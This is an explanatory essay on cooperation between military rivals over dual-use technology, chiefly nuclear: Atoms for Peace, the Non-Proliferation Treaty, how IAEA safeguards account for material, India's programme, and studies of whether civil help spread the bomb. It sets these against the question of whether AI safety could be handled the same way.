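# Civil cooperation between military rivals on dual-use technologies, and whether AI safety could follow the same pattern

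## What is a civil–military split, and why would rivals try one?

Military rivals have at times split a technology in two, cooperating on its peaceful side while competing over its military side. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States helped other countries with nuclear research and power while it kept building bombs. American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit in the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, and Americans and Russians have since lived together on the International Space Station, though both countries kept large nuclear arsenals with the other in mind. The two countries' weather services have also exchanged satellite pictures of clouds.

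Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived this question. The United States and China compete over AI for military and economic strength, but some of the harms researchers worry about, such as a serious accident or a system that escapes human control, could hurt both countries no matter which one built the system. AI safety is the research and practice aimed at preventing such harms, including those from deliberate misuse. If governments could treat AI safety as a civil field, roughly as they treat weather observation, they might cooperate on it without first settling their military rivalry.

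### Dual use and the civil carve-out

A dual-use technology has both civil and military applications. European export law uses the same idea, and its definition covers software and know-how as well as physical goods, according to *dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's summary of Regulation 2021/821. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, the Luxembourg government's guidance for exporters, gives examples including computers of a certain capacity, components that could go into a missile, and a naturally occurring strain of a virus such as Ebola. The component or virus itself does not determine which use it will serve.

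"Dual use" also has a second sense. The US National Institutes of Health use "dual use research of concern" for life-science work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops or national security. This definition classifies research by the harm it might do, regardless of who does it. *The Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 essay about neuroscience in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that one person might justify in the name of national security the same work that another might "misapply" against it. The plainer civil–military sense is the useful one for rival states, because a government that fears its rival's army will fear a lawful military use as much as a criminal one.

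A civil–military split is an agreement to cooperate on the civil uses of a technology while excluding its military uses. The parties share the civil benefits without accepting limits on any weapon. Arms control, by contrast, limits weapons, for example by capping how many missiles a state may keep or restricting where it may test them.

A carve-out is easier to sign than an arms control treaty because it leaves each side's weapons in place and doesn't require letting foreign inspectors into missile bases. An arms control treaty is harder to check when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military use from its civil use (low distinguishability), and when the technology is used so widely across a state's armed forces and economy that an inspection would reveal a lot (high integration). A carve-out avoids only some of these problems, since someone may still have to check that civil work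 stays civil.

### Where to draw the line

Governments have drawn the line between civil and military in three ways: by declared use, by institution and by product.

When the line is drawn by declared use, the owner of material that could serve civil or military purposes promises to use it for only one. For instance, a government can declare a stock of uranium as reactor fuel and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use safeguards, its system of accounting, surveillance and inspection, to check that the uranium stays in peaceful use. Research funders do something similar with far less checking. Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, required its projects to focus exclusively on civil applications, and applicants filled in an ethics checklist to show that they complied. Such a line typically fails through diversion, the moving of declared civil material or equipment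 to a military purpose.

A civil–military split can also be drawn by institution, with civil and military work assigned to different organisations. For Apollo–Soyuz, the Americans worked through NASA, a civil agency, and kept the Pentagon's own space programme out of the project. Outsiders can see this kind of split more easily than they can check a promise about how a technology will be used, because an agency has its own budget, staff and premises. But knowledge can still cross the line when engineers change jobs, and one contractor may build for both the civil agency and the air force.

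Partners who draw the line by product share what a technology produces, but each keeps the means of making it. A weather service can send a foreign counterpart a satellite picture of a storm without sending the satellite's designs. The recipient learns about the storm but very little about how to build the camera. An air force can use the picture too, so the arrangement depends on the product having modest military value or both sides having it anyway.

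### Relative gains

One reason rivals might need a civil–military split, even when civil cooperation benefits both, is that each fears the other will cheat. Liberal institutionalists, who hold that international institutions help states to cooperate, have usually modelled this fear as a prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect; if only one cooperates, that player loses 10 and the other loses nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect, so institutions can help both players considerably by exposing cheats and keeping the game going.

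Realists, who start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, reply that this solves only half the problem, because two partners can both keep their word and still gain unequally. The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) made this the centre of his case against the institutionalists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He argued that states care about relative gains (what they gain compared with a rival) as well as their own gains, because a partner who pulls ahead today may use the advantage against them later. Grieco expected a state to turn down even a large gain if its partner stood to gain more.

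He also put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for the gap between those gains. The coefficient k measures the state's concern about falling behind. When k is zero, U depends only on the state's own gain. The higher k is, the more each point of the rival's lead reduces U.

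Suppose a deal would bring a state 10 and its rival 14. The gap is 4, so U = 10 − 4k, and the state accepts only if k is below 2.5. At k = 1, the deal is worth 6 to the state. At k = 3, it is worth −2, so the state gives up a gain of 10 because its rival would gain more. More generally, as long as V is positive, the state accepts whenever W/V is less than 1 + 1/k. A state with k = 1 will let its rival gain up to twice as much as it does, while one with k = 10 will let its rival gain at most a tenth more. The rival accepts readily because the gap adds to its satisfaction, so the state that expects to gain less is the one that needs persuading.

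The size of k depends mostly on who the partner is. Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies, but a state worries much less about a friend's lead than about an enemy's. The subject of the deal also matters, and dual-use technology is a hard case. According to a reader's notes on Grieco's article (2021), institutionalists expect a lot of cooperation when the industrial gains also help the military, because the total benefits are large, while realists expect little, because an unequal share is then much more dangerous.

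A carve-out is an attempt to get round the realist prediction. Governments take the militarily useful part out of the bargain, so that whatever gap remains is one they can live with. A rival who gets more out of shared storm forecasts is an irritation; a rival who gets more out of shared missile guidance is a threat. In the terms of the formula, the parties are trying to lower k. Leakage, the failure in which civil cooperation strengthens a rival's military, undoes this twice over. It raises W, since the rival is now gaining something beyond the civil benefit, and it raises k, since the gap has become a military one. Some invented numbers show the effect:

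| The same state, three situations | V | W | k | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military uses are part of the bargain | 10 | 14 | 3 | −2 |
| A carve-out keeps them out | 10 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| The carve-out leaks | 10 | 18 | 2 | −6 |

The table keeps V and W the same in the first two rows to isolate the change in k. In practice, a carve-out also reduces the gains, because it excludes something valuable from the cooperation. It is worth doing only if concern falls faster than benefit.

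### How far to trust the formula

The formula helps keep the argument clear, but nobody can measure k. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, also objected that Grieco had left out the status quo. A state compares a deal with what it expects to happen otherwise, not with zero. It may resent an ally who will profit more than it does from a pact against a common enemy, and still sign because the alternative is destruction. The threshold of 2.5 in the example therefore holds only if having no deal is worth zero. If having no deal is worth −6, the state should cooperate whenever 10 − 4k is greater than −6, which is true for any k below 4. If the state values the status quo at 4, the threshold drops to 1.5. Rivals who believe that a common hazard threatens them can therefore accept a more lopsided deal than rivals who merely hope to save some money.

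Lieshout also noticed that the formula is less strict than the prose around it. He considered a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. If states refuse whenever a partner gains more, the first state should refuse. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state narrowly accepts. This seems to count in the formula's favour, since rivals do sign unequal agreements and a theory that ruled them out would be hard to defend.

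Robert Powell raised a deeper objection in articles from 1991 and 1994, which the blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* discusses. He argued that the debate had confused an effect with a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains, k, depends on its security environment, for example on whether attack is easier than defence, so k itself needs explaining. Two governments may therefore sign a carve-out because relations have already improved, in which case k was already low and the drafting mattered less than it seems. The same agreement might fail five years later if relations worsen, even if neither side has broken it. The success of a joint space mission is proof that the civil–military line worked only if better relations can be ruled out as the explanation.

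Drawing on R. Harrison Wagner, the post goes further and treats every good important enough to fight over as something two states divide, so that more for one is always less for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that suited China better. That seems right for land but wrong for a cloud picture, which the sender still has after sending it. Wagner's point still explains why carve-outs should work best for goods that both sides can use at once, and why any military value such a good has revives the old quarrel.

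The number of participants also matters, though scholars disagree about how much. Duncan Snidal built a model in which relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and Snidal responded with a further proof meant to show that his result did not depend on them. Even if Snidal was right, the effect would be weakest for two superpowers that deal only with each other.

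### Leakage and omission

Civil research can leak into military use without anyone stealing a blueprint or breaking a promise. Near-infrared spectroscopy, one of the techniques discussed in the Issues in Science and Technology essay, began in medicine. It measures changes in blood oxygen through the intact skull, using sensors in a kind of helmet. By 2006, researchers funded by American defence and homeland security bodies were recommending it for detecting deception, because the subject could move about while wearing it. The essay observes that a rule about researchers' intentions can hardly stop someone else from later putting benign work to hostile use. A civil-only clause like Horizon 2020's has this limit because it binds only the people who take the money, not everyone who reads their results.

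A carve-out can also fail because the main danger lies on the military side, which the agreement leaves out. The formula doesn't capture this failure, because U measures only what a state gains from the deal. Two governments could share weather data for decades, each with a high U, without becoming any safer from each other's missiles.

Exclusions can cause the same trouble inside an arms control treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons but exempts law enforcement. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports concern that the exemption may allow "calmatives", drugs that incapacitate people by acting on the nervous system. When Russian forces ended a theatre siege in 2002, many rescued hostages died of an overdose of one such drug, fentanyl.

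Any case of civil cooperation between rivals can be tested for leakage, meaning that it added to a rival's military strength, and for omission, meaning that it left out the main danger. Leakage should be measured against what the rival would have managed alone, since a state that would have built the weapon at about the same time anyway gains little from the help. Omission depends partly on what the parties set out to do. An exchange of storm pictures that never promised to prevent a war, for example, has not failed if it doesn't prevent one. Passing one test can make it harder to pass the other. The surest way to stop leakage is to share only what has no military value, but the more strictly governments do that, the more likely the agreement is to leave out the dangerous part of the technology.

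## How did Atoms for Peace separate peaceful from military nuclear work?

Peaceful and military nuclear programmes are hard to separate because they do much of the same work. A reactor that burns uranium to make electricity also produces plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or form the core of a bomb. Engineers extract the plutonium from used fuel through a chemical process called reprocessing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), American scientists developed reprocessing for the wartime bomb programme and only later found civil uses for it. Bomb designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. The plutonium in typical power-reactor fuel contains only 50 to 60 per cent, but even a first-generation bomb design could use it, according to the 2025 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm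 peace research institute. Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb.

Atoms for Peace separated peaceful from military nuclear work by declared use. It offered nuclear help to countries that promised to use it peacefully, and inspectors could check whether they kept that promise. The American government had considered relying on promises and inspectors seven years before Eisenhower's speech, but its advisers had warned against it.

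### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that nations could not achieve security by outlawing atomic weapons and relying on inspection alone to enforce the ban, which was a popular proposal at the time.

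Some of the consultants' reasons were technical. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and they would need to know as much about each process as the people running it, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Other reasons were human. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant (a type of enrichment plant) would take 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably of students too. Able people would not want such a job, and host countries would resent those who took it. The consultants also thought that a government that doubted its neighbour's promise would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

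*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as extracted by Atomic Archive, proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that made bomb material. This seemed feasible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling the ore would give the authority control over every later step. Nations and companies would keep the "safe" activities, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run power reactors, with some supervision, on "denatured" fuel, which could not readily be used in a bomb without further difficult processing. The report warned that governments would have to keep reconsidering which activities were safe, and it was right about plutonium, since SIPRI now describes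 most isotopic mixtures of it as usable in weapons.

International ownership would have made the inspectors' job much simpler. An inspector who finds a plutonium-producing reactor in national hands normally has to work out what its owner intends to do with the plutonium. Because the 1946 plan restricted activities regardless of their purpose, the reactor itself would have been a violation, and other countries would have been warned before anyone built a bomb.

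The plan also required major concessions from both future rivals. The United States would have lost its monopoly over a period of years. In an early attempt to quantify leakage, Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could cut as much as a year from the five a well-equipped country would need to build a bomb. The Soviet Union would have had to accept that the United States could keep making bombs during the early stages, with no date set for stopping. When the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, he added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before controls were introduced, and it rejected the plan.

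Better drafting probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, argues in a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who was certain in retrospect that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own. Lieshout's point about the status quo applies here. Truman was comparing the plan with an American monopoly, Stalin was comparing it with a Soviet bomb in a few years, and each could reasonably prefer the alternative. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949.

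### Eisenhower's offer

By December 1953 the United States had set off 42 test explosions and the Soviet Union had tested a device involving thermonuclear reactions. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the nuclear knowledge several nations already had would eventually reach others, possibly all of them. He proposed that the leading nuclear governments, including the Soviet Union, give some of their stockpiled uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for use in medicine, agriculture and generating electricity in regions short of power.

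Eisenhower presented the lack of inspection as an advantage. Governments could start with small contributions, he said, without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide control. Neither superpower would have to show the other anything, which made the offer much easier to accept than the 1946 plan but gave up most of what that plan was for. One of Eisenhower's four stated aims was to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, and material deposited in the bank could not be used in bombs. But each government would decide how much it could prudently spare, and nothing prevented it from making more. A state that deposited 100 kg in a year could produce another 1,000 kg and still increase its stockpile by 900 kg.

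Reducing danger was only part of the purpose of Atoms for Peace. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich accepts that Eisenhower wanted to share civil technology and prevent the spread of weapons. She says he was also trying to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks, turn public attention from its military uses to its peaceful ones, and shape the new world order. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author describe a "grand bargain" in which other countries accepted limits and oversight in exchange for technology, while the United States used its technical lead to contain Soviet influence. These motives were compatible, because a country that took an American reactor would be easier to watch and more likely to side with Washington. For the same reason, the Soviet government had grounds to see the offer as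 a move in the Cold War.

### Reactors, a conference and an agency

Congress changed American law in 1954 so that the government could share reactor technology with other countries through bilateral agreements. The United States supplied research reactors and fuel, and each recipient promised to use them peacefully and let Americans check. Robichaud's Asterisk essay describes this trade as an extension of American soft power. In August 1955, researchers from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor work that their governments had kept secret at a large United Nations scientific conference in Geneva. Later safeguards could not cover this published research, because inspectors cannot account for it the way they can count a shipment of uranium years after it arrives.

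Soviet officials objected to Eisenhower's plan. They wanted the nuclear powers to renounce the use of nuclear weapons first, and they warned that spreading power reactors would increase the supply of bomb material. The warning was sound, and the American consultants had made much the same argument in 1946. The Soviet Union nevertheless joined the negotiations and became a founding member of the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, the IAEA was unanimously approved in October 1956 and began work the following year. Its founders wanted it to promote nuclear power and discourage the spread of nuclear weapons.

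The bank of nuclear material never became important, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Eisenhower had hoped to start without inspection, but it became the IAEA's main contribution to security.

### The bargain of 1968

The technology spread quickly. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. The two superpowers then agreed that other countries should not have the bomb. This bargain was unusually easy in terms of relative gains, because a third country giving up nuclear weapons benefited both superpowers and barely changed the balance between them.

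The outcome was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them, and all other members promise not to acquire any.

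Articles III and IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty separate civil from military nuclear work. Under Article III, each member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Exporters may send such a country nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, only if safeguards cover the material involved. Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information.

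The drafters let members carry out any peaceful nuclear activity themselves, rather than reserving some for an international body. A member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium in its own plants if it declares the work and keeps it peaceful, even though the 1946 consultants had judged these activities too dangerous for national control. Robichaud observes in Asterisk that a state can therefore obey all the rules and still be "a screw's turn" from assembling a weapon. The best-known dispute about this freedom later arose over Iran's enrichment programme.

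The rules also permit some military uses of nuclear material. Under the comprehensive safeguards that NPT members without nuclear weapons accept, a state may use the material in a military activity that the treaty doesn't forbid, and the standard example is submarine propulsion. The state must make an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to use the material in explosives. Ordinary safeguards then stop while the material is in that use. A navy may therefore run on nuclear power under the NPT, provided that it doesn't carry nuclear weapons of its own. Some older agreements, which cover only particular items, forbid all military uses. The submarine rule supports Röhrlich's argument that governments had to negotiate the boundary between harmful and beneficial uses because the technology alone never determined it.

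### How inspectors check a promise

Safeguards begin when a government declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. The government also describes each plant that handles the material, including the plant's layout, how material flows through it and how the material is measured. For a new plant, it should send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors compare the design with the building and divide the site into "material balance areas", zones in which they can measure everything that enters and leaves.

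Accounting comes next. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, much as a bank does for an account, and periodically stops to measure what is physically there. The difference between the two is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A store that opens the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should hold 550 kg. If the operator finds 548 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. The missing 2 kg may be a measurement error or residue inside the pipes, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors compare the MUF with the error they expect from the instruments, and investigate further if the MUF is too large for that error to explain.

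Seals and cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera over a fuel pond records any movement of the fuel. Seals also save effort, because inspectors who find one intact don't have to measure the contents again.

Inspectors then visit the plant to verify the declaration. They compare records, count items, take samples for laboratory analysis and check the seals. The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary lists deceptions they must allow for, such as falsifying shipping records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. An operator might also hide a theft within the normal measurement error, which the glossary calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

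Speed matters as well as accuracy. The aim of NPT safeguards, as an article in the IAEA's own bulletin puts it, is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. How quickly inspectors must notice depends on how long the material would take to turn into bomb components:

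| Material taken | Estimated time to make metal bomb components |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

These times come from the IAEA glossary and assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. A yearly visit might catch the theft of natural uranium in time, but it would be nearly useless for plutonium metal.

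### Eighty kilograms in doubt

Accounting works best on things that inspectors can count. A fuel assembly is one large, numbered object. But in a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is dissolved in liquid that moves through tanks and pipes, so the operator has to estimate the amount from volumes and samples.

If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has an uncertainty of 1 per cent, that uncertainty amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The records could be off by that much even if everyone behaved honestly, and a theft of one bomb's worth would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

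The smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the 1 per cent is a standard deviation, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one out of every twenty years in which nothing is taken, they can react only to a shortfall of more than about 1.64 × 80 = 132 kg. They would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

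Operators can reduce the problem by balancing their accounts more often. With monthly balances and the same percentage error, the uncertainty falls to about 6.7 kg on a throughput of 667 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. This makes a large, sudden theft much easier to detect. But a thief who takes 2 kg a month still collects 24 kg in a year, and each month's loss is well within the error. Adding the months together helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel and the yearly uncertainty drops to about 23 kg (6.7 × √12). If one badly calibrated instrument gives the same error every month, the yearly uncertainty is still 80 kg. Inspectors at plants like this have to rely heavily on seals, cameras and their own presence, because the accounts alone cannot rule out theft.

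The 8 kg figure is also disputed. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the IAEA's numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Critics have argued that the significant quantity should be about eight times smaller, or roughly 1 kg. By that measure, the 80 kg in doubt would be enough for about eighty bombs.

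### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq's covert weapons programme got as far as it did because Iraq ran it at sites it hadn't declared, not because of measurement error. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the facilities it had declared. UN inspection teams exposed and dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Its main enrichment method was already known, since American engineers had used it at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned it.

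The IAEA's remit was already broad enough on paper, since a comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the government has declared it. In practice the agency had concentrated on checking that declared material was really there, and it had few means of testing whether declarations were complete. In the 1990s it also discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

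The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform effort called Programme 93+2. It could make some of the changes under its existing authority, but others needed new rights that only states could grant, so in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report not only its nuclear material but also related activities, including uranium mining, research on the fuel cycle and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples to look for traces of nuclear work. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in the state, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

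The protocol closed the worst of the gap, but only where governments agreed to it. According to Asterisk, 140 states had it in force in 2023. A state that plans to cheat has a reason to stay out, but other governments can at least learn from its refusal where to look.

### The states that kept the bomb

Everything described so far applies mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Other countries have different agreements with the IAEA, and the agency has different powers under each:

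| Type of agreement | Who has one | What the IAEA can check | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | NPT members without the bomb | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Diversion, and undeclared material or work anywhere in the state |
| Item-specific | States outside the NPT: India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the items in the agreement | Diversion or misuse of those items |
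| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Plants it chooses from a list the state provides | Removal of material in breach of the agreement |

A voluntary offer lets inspectors into some American or Chinese civil plants, but they learn nothing about the weapons complex, which the government leaves off the list. The inspections also do not show that the state's civil industry is separate from its military one. The nuclear powers had little reason to secretly divert material from civil plants in any case, since they could lawfully make bomb material in military ones.

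Article VI of the NPT commits all members, including those with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons, according to Robichaud's Asterisk essay. Separate arms control treaties had limited some of those weapons, but the civil system covered none of them. Eisenhower had named smaller stockpiles as one of his aims, so by his own standard Atoms for Peace did not address the main danger between the two rivals.

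## Did peaceful nuclear help spread the bomb?

Atoms for Peace and the programmes that followed it brought reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most of those countries still have none, but a few used civil help to build a bomb, and India is the clearest case. Political scientists have since drawn opposite conclusions from overlapping data about whether India was an exception.

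### India's reactor

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India heavy water to run it. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so the reactor could use natural uranium, which India could mine for itself. Reactors of this type are also among the best for making weapons plutonium. India promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and neither insisted on inspections.

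The reactor started up in 1960. India then built its own reprocessing plant, and in May 1974 it used the reactor's plutonium in a device that it exploded under the Rajasthan desert. The agreements allowed only peaceful uses, but the two sides had not agreed on whether those included explosions. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and could argue that it had kept its word, since the agreements didn't explicitly rule out explosions. This argument was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had both experimented with nuclear explosives for large earthworks, and the NPT, which India had not signed, has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. But Canada and the United States had both warned India before the test that they would regard any explosion as a breach.

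Exporters reacted by tightening their rules. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of items that a country could import only under IAEA safeguards, and the main suppliers began meeting in London to agree common guidelines (Robichaud, Asterisk). In 1977 the IAEA decided to stop helping with enrichment and reprocessing. American law went further in 1978, according to Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). It required any country without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built alone, before buying from the United States. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had grown out of the London meetings, adopted the same condition in 1992.

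The CIA had expected a wave of new nuclear powers and listed ten countries that could follow India. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still considers the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons a relative success, though it sees new reasons to doubt that this success will last.

The new export rules shut India out of most nuclear trade for three decades. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that Washington made the deal because it wanted a strong India to balance China. In objections published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), experts doubted that the deal would bring India much closer to American aims and thought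 it could damage the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

To make the trade possible, India published a plan in 2006 that divided its nuclear facilities into two lists. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, on the civil list and agreed to open them to IAEA inspectors in stages. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did the weapons complex and the fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. India also promised to close the old Canadian reactor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 condition in 2008.

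This division between civil and military reactors was easier to check than the 1950s promise, because inspectors could see which list each reactor was on. But the Indian government chose the lists itself and kept enough reactors off the civil one to go on making bomb material.

### Imported fuel and home-mined uranium

India's plan created a problem that safeguards on the civil reactors couldn't solve. In the years before the deal took effect, India's mines could not fully supply its power stations with uranium. Foreign uranium would relieve the shortage, but even if every tonne of it stayed where India said it was, each could free a tonne of Indian uranium for weapons.

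Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year. Its power reactors need 400 tonnes, and a military reactor that makes plutonium needs 30. If the military reactor comes first, the power reactors get 270 tonnes and run at about two-thirds of capacity. If the country then imports 250 tonnes for the power reactors on its civil list, the other power reactors need only 150 tonnes from the mines. After the military reactor takes its 30, 120 tonnes are left over. A tonne of natural uranium yields a little under a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium, so the spare uranium could in principle yield about 100 kg, enough for a dozen bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each.

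These numbers are invented, but they also show why the effect is hard to establish. The weapons programme can't use the spare 120 tonnes of uranium unless it has more reactors to irradiate them in. The military reactor was already getting its full 30 tonnes before the imports, so in the short run the imports produce more electricity but no more plutonium. They do make a larger arsenal easier to build, because the government no longer has to choose between using its uranium for bombs and using it for power stations.

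Imported fuel helped enlarge India's arsenal if a shortage of uranium was limiting it, but made little difference if the limit was reactor capacity or the number of weapons India wanted. An outsider would need India's records of its unsafeguarded uranium to tell which limit applied, and the agreement leaves those records on the military side.

### Four ways of counting help

India shows that civil help can reach a weapons programme. To find out how often it does, researchers have compared countries over several decades, checking whether those that received help were more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, looked at civil nuclear cooperation agreements between governments. Matthew Kroenig (2010) concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of help, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) on technical projects run by the IAEA. Miller asked only about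 power reactors. Much of their disagreement comes from these definitions:

| Study | What counts as help | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civil cooperation agreements | 1950–2000 | Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Help with bomb design, bomb material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants | From 1945 | Recipients were more likely to get the bomb |
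| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects on uranium, nuclear fuel and reactors | 1972–2000 | Countries with more projects were more likely to have a weapons programme |
| Miller | Power reactors, working or under construction | 1954–2000 | No clear effect on starting a programme |

Fuhrmann makes the broadest claim, arguing that civil help lowers the cost of a weapons programme by spreading expertise and equipment, and that it also creates a nuclear bureaucracy with an interest in pursuing weapons. In his dissertation he tested the argument with Cox regression, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a country starts a weapons programme at a given time if it hasn't already. In his 2009 article he adds case studies of India and Pakistan and concludes that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk of proliferation.

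The agreements are a rough measure of help, however. Miller found more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that had signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Fuhrmann also adds up agreements over time, so one signed in 1958 still counts in full in 1998, even if the equipment has broken and the scientists have retired.

Kroenig was one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an exchange of letters in the same journal. In his own research, he attributes the danger to a much smaller class of help, which six suppliers gave to twelve recipients. His result is plausible, but it is weaker evidence about a civil carve-out than Fuhrmann's, because handing over a bomb design goes beyond peaceful cooperation and because a few cases can determine the result when there are only twelve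 recipients.

Brown and Kaplow's evidence bears more directly on the peaceful bargain, because the IAEA offers technical help as a benefit of membership. They counted each country's active IAEA projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as prospecting for uranium or running a reactor. A country with the average number of projects (0.7) had a 0.14 per cent chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. For an otherwise similar country with 4.1 projects, the chance was 0.75 per cent, more than five times as high. For a country that resembled Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects added 12 percentage points to the chance.

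Once Brown and Kaplow included IAEA projects in their model, agreements between governments no longer had a statistically significant effect, and neither did the sensitive help Kroenig studied. This casts only a little doubt on the two earlier findings, because Brown and Kaplow's data start in 1972 and leave out most of the first nuclear programmes.

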